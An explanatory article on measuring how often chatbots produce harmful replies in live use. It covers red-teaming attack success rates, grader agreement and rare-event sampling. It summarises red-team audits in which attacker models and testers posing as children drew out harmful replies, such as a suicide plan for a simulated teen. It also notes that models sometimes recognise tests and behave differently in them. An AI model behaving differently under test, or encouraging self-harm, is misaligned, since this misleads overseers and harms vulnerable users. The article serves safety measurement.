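# Estimating how often chatbots produce harmful outputs in live use

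## Why test results do not show how often harm occurs

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude hold many millions of conversations a day, and some of their replies are harmful, such as those that encourage a depressed person to self-harm or explain how to build a bomb. A *harmful output* is a chatbot reply that meets a written definition of harm, whether or not anyone is hurt as a result. The *prevalence* of harmful outputs is the share of a stated set of replies, conversations or users in which one occurs during a stated period. For example, it might be the share of last week's conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm. The *denominator*, the full set that the rate is a share of, would then be all of last week's conversations.

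The rate of harmful outputs in live use is hard to measure. Developers need it to know whether a change to the model has helped, and regulators need it to judge how large a problem they face. Many of the percentages reported in the news come from tests designed to make the chatbot fail, and they are percentages of the prompts that the testers chose.

### Red-teaming and the attack success rate

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points before somebody hostile does. With a chatbot, a tester, or often another language model, usually writes requests meant to draw out a harmful reply and records what comes back. A *grader*, which can be a person or a model, decides whether each reply meets the definition of harm. The share of attempts that succeed is the *attack success rate*. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed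 76 papers on red-teaming and found that 66 reported this rate.

The rate of successful attacks depends at least as much on the attack as on the chatbot. Wan and colleagues put the same 520 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, under two different attacks. A human grader counted 5.0% of the replies to the first attack as successes. For each of the eight automated graders they tried, the rate was at least 58 percentage points higher under the second attack than under the first. The rate also varied by grader, from 1.9% to 7.7% across the automated graders on identical replies to the first attack.

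The result also depends on how many times the tester tries each request. If a chatbot produces harmful output on 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, a tester who tries each request 50 times and counts every request that yields harmful output at least once will report a rate of about 40%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying quantity, which has no meaning until the testers specify what counts as success, which distribution of harmful requests they are drawing from and what the attacker may do. A different distribution gives a different quantity. The paper therefore argues that the evidence often fails to support comparisons between attack success rates. Reading an attack success rate as a rate of harm in live use is even harder to justify, because red-teamers don't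 normally draw their prompts at random from live conversations.

### The live rate as a weighted sum

Sort all of a chatbot's conversations into kinds of situation: a user wants help with homework, a user is in despair, a user is trying to trick the model, and so on. The live rate is then

live rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each w is the share of all conversations that fall into one situation, and each f is the share of *those* conversations in which the model produces the harmful output. The w's add up to 1. Red-teaming gives estimates of f for a few situations, generally the hostile ones. It gives no estimate of any w.

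Some numbers help here. Take an invented chatbot, the *example service*, with 1 million weekly users who hold 7 million conversations a week. In one conversation out of every 10,000 it produces a reply that encourages self-harm. That is a live rate of 0.01%, or 700 such replies a week. (We know the true rate only because the service is invented. The operator of a real one would have to estimate it.)

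A red team sends the example service provocative prompts about self-harm, and 40% of them get a harmful reply. If conversations like these make up 1 in 4,000 of the live total, and the model never fails anywhere else, the live rate is 40% of 1 in 4,000, which is the 0.01% we started with. If they make up 1 in 40, the live rate is 1%, or 70,000 harmful replies a week. The model and its test score are the same in both cases, but the second case has 100 times as many harmful replies.

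The overall rate of harm could also reach 1% if provocative conversations stayed at 1 in 4,000 but the model failed in just under 1% of all other conversations too, which the red team never tested. The test score therefore doesn't measure how common the tested situations are or how the model behaves in the rest.

Real traffic would have many more kinds of situation than two. Here is one way in which the 700 replies a week could arise, again with invented figures:

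| Situation | Conversations a week | Share with a harmful reply | Harmful replies a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| User deliberately tries to draw out encouragement of self-harm | 350 | 40% | 140 |
| User is in distress and is not trying to provoke anything | 7,000 | 5% | 350 |
| Everything else | 6,992,650 | 0.003% | 210 |
| All conversations | 7,000,000 | 0.01% | 700 |

On these figures, the developer could fix every weakness the red team found, cut the attack success rate from 40% to zero, and still have 560 harmful replies a week. Half of the original harmful replies went to people in distress who never attacked the model. A real service might look nothing like this, but the developer can't find out by testing additional provocative prompts.

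The test score is a ceiling on the rate of harm in live use if the testers have found the situation in which the model fails most often, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest f. But testers who attack the model may still miss that situation. For example, a lonely user's months-long relationship with a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations is hard to reproduce in a test. Even a valid ceiling of 40% is of little use, since for the example service it comes to 2.8 million conversations a week.

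### Two tests from 2026

The first test is an audit from McGill University in Canada. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI against six categories of harm named in a Canadian bill, including inducing children to harm themselves, inciting violence and terrorism. The researchers wrote ten target behaviours and ran each in English and in French, up to three times per system. In each run, one language model had up to 20 turns to try to elicit the harmful content. Another graded every reply, and the attack counted as successful if any reply was convincing and specific enough to pass a fixed threshold. Of 420 valid runs, 145 (35%) produced harmful content.

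That 35% is itself a weighted sum, whose weights come from the audit's design. The researchers tested three of the products through both the public app and the API, the interface that other software connects to, and tested Meta AI only through its app. Each of the resulting seven systems had 60 runs, so each counts for a seventh of the total, however many people use it. Their individual rates ranged from 2% to 67%. Three of the ten target behaviours concerned terrorism and extremism, which presumably do not make up three-tenths of harmful outputs in ordinary use. Counting only the public apps lowers the figure to 29% (70 of 240 runs). Both figures are correct averages over different sets of attacks, but neither set is a sample of what Canadians type into chatbots.

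Steel and colleagues say their attacker stands for a determined user with some knowledge of how to get past a refusal, not for someone who simply asks. They also call their findings a lower bound, partly because models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. The findings can reasonably be read as a lower bound on how vulnerable the products are to attack, but 35% is not a lower bound on the share of live conversations that end in harmful content, because that share could be thousands of times smaller.

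The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online harms, published the second test, *Safety Not Found*, in November 2026. Its researchers posed as children and graded ChatGPT's responses. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), 41% of the responses were harmful. The share rose to 82% when the researchers added simple techniques for getting round the safeguards. The article gives neither the number of responses nor the grading rules, so the 41% is hard to interpret even as a test result.

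The two figures are more informative together than either is alone, because the same group tested the same chatbot and got twice the rate after changing how it asked. The 41% figure does not show how often ChatGPT answers children harmfully, though a parent who reads the headline may well take it to mean two times in five. Estimating that would require knowing how often real children raise these subjects, what words they use, and how ChatGPT responds to them the rest of the time.

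### What a provoked failure does establish

The tests are still useful without an estimate of prevalence. A single harmful reply proves that the product can produce it and that a safeguard meant to stop it failed.

The text of the reply also shows how severe the failure is. In two of six attempts in the McGill audit, Gemini's app completed a case file on a fictional 14-year-old's overdose, including the amount taken and the toxic threshold. Steel and colleagues contrast such content, which a user could act on directly, with the output of some other successful attempts, such as a generic bullying message. An earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reported in *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, also recorded how long the failure took. ChatGPT wrote a suicide plan for a simulated 13-year-old within 65 minutes.

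Tests can also show that a product doesn't do what its company promised. OpenAI had said that ChatGPT for Teens would notify parents of dangerous chats. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which the watchdog group Common Sense Media released in October 2026, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Given OpenAI's promise, that is a serious finding whatever the rate in live use. OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The objection is relevant because a failed test is a counterexample only if the testers used the product as it really runs. Whether or not OpenAI is right, the tests don't show how common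 the problem is in live use.

A passed test is much weaker evidence than a failed one. In the McGill audit, repeated runs at the same target on the same system had mixed results in 27% of cases, with some attacks succeeding and others failing, so one refusal is little guide to the next attempt. Part of this variation arose because the attacking model wrote new prompts for each run.

### The parallel with drug safety

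Drug trials have long had a similar problem. Before a regulator approves a drug, the manufacturer tests it on a few hundred to a few thousand volunteers. If the drug causes liver failure in one patient out of 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including even one case, and doctors might attribute a single case to chance. The volunteers also differ from the people who will later take the drug, partly because trials often leave out pregnant women, the very old and people who take several other medicines. Chouldechova and colleagues also draw the comparison with medicine. They argue that a claim that a treatment works better extends from the study's participants to a wider population of patients, and that this step needs its own justification.

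With both drugs and chatbots, rare harms and harms to people whom the testers did not think of tend to come to light only in use. Drug regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval. They collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, follow chosen groups of patients or hospitals closely, and inspect manufacturers' records. Each of these methods has a possible counterpart for chatbots.

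The parallel with drug trials is imperfect. Drug trials tend to select healthier people and so may understate harm, whereas red-teaming selects hostile prompts and so usually overstates how often harm occurs. Chatbots also change from month to month, unlike tablets. Google released a new version of one Gemini model during the McGill audit, and the researchers repeated their API tests on it. The overall attack success rate rose only from 58% to 62%, but successes on self-harm fell from 10 of 12 runs to 4 of 12, while successes on the cyberbullying of children rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. The counts are small, but changes that large make last month's safety record a doubtful guide to this month's product. Even on a single day, the ChatGPT app served the researchers' free account mostly one model but sometimes another, and it occasionally switched models mid-conversation.

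Exposure to a chatbot is also harder to define than a drug dose, which is measured in milligrams. A conversation may last one turn or several hundred, and the user writes part of it, so two people counted as having the same exposure may have had quite different conversations.

The last difference favours the chatbot developer. A drug company doesn't know who took its tablets, but a chatbot's developer generally has the conversations on its servers, both harmful and harmless, so it already has the denominator and could draw a sample from it. However, its logs seldom show what the person did after closing the app. *Realised harm*, an injury or loss to which a chatbot's output contributed, mostly happens where the developer has no record of it.

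## Define the harm and choose what to count

Before sampling, a developer has to decide what counts as one harmful event and what total to divide the number of events by. Either decision can change the published rate tenfold, even if the chatbot stays the same.

### Distress, risky features, harmful outputs and realised harm

Suppose a user of the example service writes that she no longer wants to be alive. Her message is a sign of distress, which is a fact about the user rather than the chatbot. The chatbot answers that it loves her and understands her better than anyone else does. This is a risky feature of a reply because it may draw her away from people who could help, though it doesn't encourage injury. Later she writes that her family would cope better without her, and the chatbot agrees. That reply encourages self-harm, so it is a harmful output. If she then injures herself and the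 conversation contributed, the injury is a realised harm.

Any of the four can occur without the others. Many people who mention suicidal thoughts to a chatbot get an acceptable reply, and many who get a harmful reply presumably come to no harm. The example service has 7,000 conversations a week with a distressed user and 700 harmful replies, so a journalist who confused the two figures would overstate the number of harmful replies tenfold.

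In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) coded user disclosures and chatbot behavior separately in the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 of the 391,562 messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient, a risky feature, in 21.2% of their messages. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of the suicidal disclosures. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. None of these figures estimates a rate among chatbot users in general, because everyone in the sample was included because of a reported harm.

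A developer can look for distress, risky features and harmful outputs in its logs, but it can seldom look for realised harm there. For this reason, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, mainly measured the potential for harm. From here on, the event to count is the harmful output.

### Writing a definition that graders can apply

"A reply that encourages self-harm" is too loose to grade by. Two careful graders could disagree about a reply that sympathises with a user's wish to die and does nothing to discourage it. A scale of severity with a stated cut-off settles many such cases in advance. The example service might use this one:

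| Level | What the reply does | Counts as harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Acknowledges the user's feelings and discourages self-harm or points to help | No |
| Mild | Ignores a clear sign of risk | No |
| Moderate | Agrees that the user is a burden, or presents self-harm as a reasonable way to cope | Yes |
| Severe | Urges the user to act, or gives information that would help them do so | Yes |

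The estimated rate depends heavily on the severity cut-off. Suppose 630 of the 700 weekly replies are moderate and 70 are severe, and another 2,800 are mild. Counting only the severe replies gives a rate of one in 100,000 conversations, while counting all three levels gives one in 2,000.

Sharma and colleagues used the same four level names, with a description for each. In rating a chatbot's potential to distort a user's view of reality, they treated failing to correct a mistaken statistic as mild and confirming a delusion as severe. They rated the user's vulnerability on a separate scale, which is worth copying because a combined score would rise whenever more vulnerable people joined the service, even if the replies stayed the same.

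Another approach is to score how likely a reply is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, then combine the scores. It is unclear whether graders can judge likelihood and severity separately. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies, and their scores for the two had a correlation of 0.91.

Graders also need worked examples of borderline cases. Moore and colleagues wrote up to 12 positive and 12 negative examples for each of their codes, with reasons, and revised them over three rounds of comparing human verdicts with a model's. Role-play was persistently hard to grade because a character's despair can read like the user's own, and euphemisms for suicide are also difficult. Some categories stayed harder than others. When two of the researchers checked every message the model had flagged,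 they upheld 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts.

The definition should also specify whether a reply counts when the user tried to provoke it. Sharma and colleagues excluded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. If the example service excluded users who were deliberately trying to get the chatbot to encourage self-harm, its weekly count would fall from 700 to 560.

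### How much of the conversation the grader sees

A request for help with a letter to one's sister looks harmless on its own, but the letter may be a suicide note if the user said an hour earlier that they planned to die that night. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risks like this, which can emerge over many turns or across separate conversations.

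Researchers have shown their graders different amounts of text. Moore and colleagues showed graders the message they were grading and the three before it, although half of the conversations in their logs had 14 messages or more. Sharma and colleagues showed graders whole conversations, but couldn't link conversations from the same user. With either method, a grader could miss the meaning of the letter if the warning came early enough.

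The same reply can be judged safe or unsafe depending on what the grader knows about the person asking. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade chatbots' advice on health and money, with and without seeing a profile of the user. For highly vulnerable people, the average score fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the grader saw the profile. The gap did not close when the researchers added details to the prompts that users said they would be likely to disclose. The researchers hadn't validated the grader against human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but scores dropped for all three chatbots and on both topics.

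The developer has to choose whether to judge a reply by the information available to the chatbot or by the user's real circumstances. The real circumstances are closer to what matters, but logs rarely record them. For a rate based on logs, a workable rule is to show the grader everything the chatbot had access to when it replied, including any memory of earlier conversations.

Some harm builds up even though no single reply is severe enough to count. A chatbot might go along with a user's hopelessness a little further in each of 40 replies, all of them mild on the scale above. A grader who judges replies one at a time would count none of them. To catch such cases, the definition needs another rule, for instance that a conversation counts if its replies taken together amount to moderate encouragement. The rule counts conversations, so a rate per reply no longer makes sense. Likewise, harm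 that builds across several conversations can only be counted per user.

### Measuring whether graders agree

To test a definition, the developer has two people grade the same conversations independently. *Raw agreement* is the share of conversations on which they reach the same verdict. *Cohen's kappa* corrects this for luck:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would match if each gave the same number of "harmful" verdicts as before but handed them out at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here are two invented exercises, one on a random sample from the example service and one on conversations picked because many of them looked harmful:

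| | 10,000 random conversations | 200 picked conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders say harmful | 1 | 80 |
| Only grader A says harmful | 4 | 10 |
| Only grader B says harmful | 4 | 10 |
| Neither says harmful | 9,991 | 100 |
| Raw agreement | 99.92% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 99.90% | 50.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Raw agreement on the random conversations was 99.92%, but nearly all of it came from harmless conversations about things like homework and recipes. Of the nine conversations that at least one grader flagged, both flagged only one. If grader B had marked everything harmless, raw agreement would have risen to 99.95% and kappa would have dropped to zero.

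Statisticians have long criticised how kappa behaves when one category dominates. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives a case in which observed agreement is high and kappa is negative. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* covers the objections that kappa unrealistically assumes graders guess at random and that it tends to underestimate agreement on rare categories. An alternative index, AC1, avoids the low values, but for the random sample above it is 0.999, which hides the disagreement just as raw agreement does. The simplest remedy is to publish the four counts along with whichever index the developer prefers.

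A random sample contains too few harmful replies to test a definition of a rare harm, so graders need a set with extra suspected cases. For each code, Moore and colleagues took 10 messages that their model had flagged and 10 random ones. Agreement among the human graders was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. That figure applies to this mix of messages and doesn't carry over directly to live traffic.

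A model can grade consistently and still be inaccurate. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), four language models graded the same simulated conversations five times each, and each model's agreement with itself was between 0.92 and 0.98. But when one of them, GPT-4o, disagreed with clinicians, it most commonly chose "High Potential for Harm" where the clinician chose "Best Practice", the opposite end of the scale.

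### When experts disagree

The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed poorly despite a shared rubric and a 90-minute training session. Their intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities rated. Values under 0.40 conventionally count as poor. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed. The intraclass correlation also falls when the replies are very similar, which may explain part of the result.

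The psychiatrists' disagreement was systematic. One wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 for how they handled the limits of the chatbot's role. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help. More training for the raters might not settle this, since both positions are defensible.

Other groups have achieved much higher agreement. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among trained clinicians. Its developers had narrowed the questions and arranged them so that each answer determines the next question. The contrast suggests that experts can apply a narrow rule consistently even if they would disagree about the best reply. Jafari and colleagues object that long training may produce conformity rather than independent judgement.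 That is a serious objection to treating the verdicts as the truth about good care, but less serious for a prevalence estimate, which mainly needs graders to apply one published rule in the same way, so that readers who disagree with the rule can see what it was.

Suppose three experts interpret the example service's definition differently and would flag 350, 700 and 1,400 replies a week. Suppose also that each stricter expert flags everything the more lenient ones do. Counting only the replies that all three flag gives 350, counting those that at least two flag gives 700, and counting those that any of them flags gives 1,400. The average, about 817, doesn't match any expert's count. A larger sample won't narrow this range, because it comes from the experts' different interpretations of the definition. The developer should publish the range and say which rule produced the headline figure.

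### Per reply, per conversation or per user

Assume the example service sends an average of 10 replies per conversation, or 70 million replies a week, and that its 700 harmful replies fall in 700 different conversations. Those replies might reach 700 people once each or 70 people 10 times each.

| Unit | Weekly total | Rate if 700 users are affected | Rate if 70 users are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
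| Chatbot reply | 70 million | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Conversation | 7 million | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| User | 1 million | 0.07% | 0.007% |

A company that wanted a small number could publish 0.001% and a critic could publish 0.07%, and both figures would be true. If the company also counted users' messages in the denominator, its figure would halve.

The user rate falls tenfold when the harm is concentrated, although the situation is arguably worse because 70 people now receive encouragement to harm themselves more than once a day. The rates per reply and per conversation don't change, so they can't be used to detect the difference. Harm could realistically be concentrated, since some of the people Moore and colleagues studied had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. A developer who publishes a user rate should therefore also publish how many events the affected users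 experienced.

User rates also depend on the length of the period. Over four weeks, with the same million users, the user rate would rise to 0.28% if 700 new people were affected each week, but stay at 0.007% if the same 70 people were affected every week. The rate per conversation would be 0.01% in both cases.

The best unit depends on the question. Replies or conversations work best for comparing two versions of a model, because heavier use of the app won't change the rate by itself. A regulator who wants to know how many people are exposed needs to count users. Published figures use several units. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives OpenAI's rates per 100,000 turns. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives shares of both users and messages, but these measure signs of distress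 rather than harmful outputs.

### What the denominator leaves out

No developer measures all of its traffic. Williams and colleagues left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT doesn't keep in the user's history), employees' conversations, business accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with a file attached. They therefore describe their rates as most representative of the traffic that remained. OpenAI's general usage statistics also exclude some accounts. For the first version, OpenAI drew its sample only from accounts with a declared age of at least 18, and *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage.

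Leaving out some conversations biases the rate if harm is more or less common in them than in the rest. Suppose that a tenth of the example service's conversations are temporary, and that they contain half of the harmful replies because people choose them for subjects they want to keep private. Leaving them out gives 350 in 6.3 million, or 0.0056%, a little over half the true rate. Suppose also that three-tenths of conversations come from businesses and contain only seven harmful replies. Leaving out only those gives 693 in 4.9 million, or 0.014%, which is too high. A developer who left out both would get 0.0082%, which is close to the true rate only because the two errors partly cancel.

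For other exclusions even the direction is hard to guess:

- **API traffic** includes dull office software, but also companion apps that other companies build on the same model with their own instructions.
- **Minors** may be more easily harmed, and they may also get stricter safeguards. Filtering by declared age also leaves in any child who gave a false one.
- **Languages** matter twice, because a chatbot may behave worse in a language it has seen less of and the grader may also be worse at noticing. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* warns that automated classifiers can make mistakes with multilingual conversations. Moore and colleagues left out eight logs that were not in English.
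- **Attachments** are often work documents, but a user may also upload a diary or a photograph of an injury.

The developer can usually count the conversations it leaves out even if it can't read them, and can use that count to work out how far off the measured rate might be. If a tenth of traffic were missing and had five times the rate of harmful outputs as the rest, the true rate would be 1.4 times the measured one. If half were missing, the true rate would be three times the measured one.

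### What a published rate must state

- **Event:** whether the figure counts distress, risky features, harmful outputs or realised harms, with the full written definition and the severity cut-off.
- **Provoked replies:** whether they count.
- **Grading:** who or what graded the conversations, how much of each the grader saw, and how the developer handled harm that builds up.
- **Agreement:** the four counts for each pair of graders, how the developer chose the test set, and the rule for settling disputes.
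- **Unit:** replies, messages, conversations or users, with the numerator and denominator as whole numbers. For users, also what makes someone an active user and how many events each affected user had.
- **Period and product:** the dates, the app or interface, and the model versions in use.
- **Exclusions:** each kind of traffic left out, its share of the total, and the likely direction of the bias.
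- **Sampling:** how the developer chose the conversations, how many it graded, and the margin of error.
- **Changes:** anything in the definition, grader or exclusions that differs from the last published figure.

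## Draw a random sample and calculate the rate

Once a developer has a definition and a denominator, it can estimate the rate by grading randomly chosen conversations and counting the harmful ones. We assume for now that the graders never make a mistake. The rate is still hard to estimate because harmful conversations are rare. At the example service, only 1 in 10,000 is harmful.

### A simple random sample

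In a *simple random sample*, every conversation in the week's log has the same chance of selection. If the developer grades n conversations and finds x harmful ones, the estimated rate is x/n. A sample of 30,000 conversations from the example service would typically contain about three harmful ones, and an count of exactly three would give the true rate, 0.01%. The count varies by chance, so about one such sample in 20 would contain no harmful conversations, and about one in 12 would contain six or more, making the estimate at least twice the true rate.

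Developers can express this uncertainty as a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook method, the Wald interval, takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For three events in 30,000 it runs from −0.001% to 0.021%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval doesn't have this problem:

(x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²), where z = 1.96

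For the same sample, the interval runs from 0.0034% to 0.029%, or about 240 to 2,060 harmful replies a week. Even after grading 30,000 conversations, the developer can't tell whether the weekly total is in the hundreds or the thousands.

A sample the size of an opinion poll would be too small if harmful outputs are rare. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated that with a sample of about 600, the Wald interval would contain a true rate of 1 in 10,000 only 5.8% of the time. The other 94% of samples contain no events, so the Wald interval runs from zero to zero.

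### When the sample contains no harmful replies

If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no harmful replies in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, known as the *rule of three*. A developer who finds no harmful replies in 1,000 conversations can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%, but at the example service that could still mean up to 21,000 a week. Finding none in 30,000 lowers the limit to 0.01%, or 700 a week.

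Drug safety researchers use the same rule. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller after its approval, was designed to follow 1,250 patients. If none of them had a liver problem, the researchers could be 95% confident that the real rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells companies to use the rule, instead of the rate of spontaneous reports, to assign a frequency to some side effects discovered only after approval. The same paper warns that treating the upper limit as an estimate can make a side effect look more common than it is, because a small study will always have a high limit.

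### How many conversations to grade

For a rare event, the useful way to state a margin of error is as a share of the rate itself. A margin of one percentage point sounds tight but is 100 times the rate at the example service. With a relative margin e, the sample size McGrath and Burke derive from the Wald interval is

n = z²(1 − p) / (e²p)

When p is small, the expected number of events in that sample, np, is close to z²/e², whatever the rate. For a margin of ±20% the developer needs about 96 events, and the rate only determines how many conversations it has to grade to find them. At 1 in 10,000:

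| Margin of error | Events needed | Conversations to grade | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15 | 154,000 | 2,600 hours |
| ±20% | 96 | 960,000 | 16,000 hours |
| ±10% | 384 | 3.84 million | 64,000 hours |

McGrath and Burke recommend a relative margin between 10% and 50%. They found that the Wald, Wilson and two other common intervals perform fairly similarly once the sample is large enough to achieve a margin in that range, so the number of events matters more than the choice of formula.

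The calculation requires a guess at the very rate the developer is trying to estimate. If the true rate were half the guess, 960,000 conversations would yield 48 events and a margin of error of about ±28%. A pilot sample of 30,000 conversations would at least show whether the guess is far off.

The developer can use a slightly smaller sample because the week's log is finite. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) shows that, for a sample of n from a population of N, one can replace n in the Wilson formula with n(N − 1)/(N − n). With this correction, about 844,000 of the 7 million conversations are enough for ±20%. The correction applies only to claims about that week's conversations, so a developer should not use it to estimate the model's underlying rate, for example to predict next week's.

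### Sampling risky conversations more often

Few developers would pay people to read 844,000 conversations. A cheap automated classifier can give every conversation a risk score, and the developer can then sample high-scoring conversations more often. Taken alone, the share of harmful replies in such a sample would be far too high. The developer corrects for this by *inverse-probability weighting*, in which each harmful conversation counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection:

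estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

Here N is the number of conversations in the log, πᵢ is the chance that conversation i was sampled, and yᵢ is 1 if that conversation was harmful and 0 if not. The sum runs over the sampled conversations. If the developer samples one in 10 of the conversations that mention self-harm and one in 1,000 of the rest, each harmful conversation in the sample counts as 10 if it mentions self-harm and as 1,000 if it doesn't.

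The estimate is unbiased even if the risk score is poor, as long as the developer knows every selection probability and none of them is zero. A poor score only widens the interval. But if the developer never samples conversations below some score, it can't learn anything about harm in them.

### How Pinterest samples

The image-sharing platform Pinterest has used this approach daily for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which measures views of content that users post, not chatbot replies. The rate is the share of a day's views that were of content that breaks a given policy, so an image that 1,000 people saw counts 1,000 times.

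Each piece of content receives a sampling weight:

weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from the models Pinterest already uses to enforce its rules. The constant gives even the lowest-scoring content some chance of selection. Content with no score yet gets a substitute score, such as the day's median. A program reads the day's log once and draws a fixed number of items, with each item's chance of selection based on its weight. A language model that can read images then labels each selected item, following a prompt that policy experts have reviewed. People check a random subsample of the labels.

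To calculate the rate, Pinterest divides each sampled item's views by its selection probability, then divides the total for violating items by the total for all items. Views also determine the selection probability, so they cancel, and each item counts roughly in proportion to 1 divided by its risk score. A violating item with a score of 0.01 therefore counts about 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9. Dobi and colleagues calculate a 95% interval from the spread of these weighted results. They also draw many new samples from the day's sample, a method called *bootstrapping*, to check whether a few heavily weighted items dominate the estimate.

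Using the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Typical settings use 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, enough to detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% of the average rate, assuming errors on different days are independent. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential.

Favouring risky items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, Dobi and colleagues found that weighting the sample by the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Weighting by the fourth power of the score raised the share of violating items to 20%, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the estimate. They also simulated a risk score that had become less accurate. The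 estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the interval widened by up to 63%.

If a risk score raised the share of harmful conversations elevenfold at the example service, 100,000 graded conversations would contain about 110 harmful ones instead of 10. That would give a margin of ±19% at best, and unequal weights would widen it. The method would also be less efficient for a chatbot than for Pinterest, because one label on a popular image covers thousands of views, whereas usually only one person sees a chatbot's reply.

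### Harm in the unflagged conversations

A simpler design is to divide the conversations into groups, called *strata*, and draw a random sample from each. Suppose the example service has an automated screen that flags 1% of conversations, including 90% of the harmful ones. The 70,000 flagged conversations then contain 630 harmful replies, and the 6.93 million unflagged ones contain 70.

The developer grades 2,000 flagged conversations and finds about 18 harmful replies, which scales up to 630 a week. It also grades 8,000 unflagged conversations, where the expected number of harmful replies is 0.08, so there is a 92% chance of finding none. If it found none, the developer would be tempted to report that there are 630 harmful replies a week and that the screen misses nothing.

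By the rule of three, however, a sample of 8,000 with no harmful replies is compatible with a rate as high as 0.0375% among the unflagged conversations. That is about 2,600 harmful replies a week, or 0.037% of all conversations, almost four times the true total. The screen might be catching 90% of harmful replies or only 20%, and this sample can't show which.

In the other 8% of cases, the developer would probably find one harmful reply among the unflagged conversations. That reply would stand for 866 others like it and raise the estimate to about 1,500 a week. The method is unbiased because its estimates average 700, but almost every estimate is either somewhat too low or more than twice the true number.

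Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of documents for evidence. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample of the documents a search left behind may contain nothing relevant, giving the misleading impression that the search found everything. Anyone who checks their own search by the point estimate alone therefore has an incentive to keep the sample small. A developer assessing its own screen has the same incentive, which is a good reason to ask for the upper limit of the confidence interval.

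Webber recommends putting most of the grading into the unflagged part, and found that a split of 20% flagged to 80% unflagged worked reasonably well across a range of searches. The example above already uses that split and fails anyway, because 8,000 conversations are too few for an event this rare. Grading more of them helps, at a cost:

| Unflagged conversations graded | Harmful replies expected | Chance of finding none | Upper limit on weekly total if none found |
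|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.08 | 92% | 2,600 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 36% | 208 |
| 300,000 | 3.0 | 5% | 69 |

For a margin of about ±20% on the overall rate, the most efficient design would require grading around 33,000 flagged conversations and 109,000 unflagged ones. That is still a lot of reading, though only a sixth of what a simple random sample would require.

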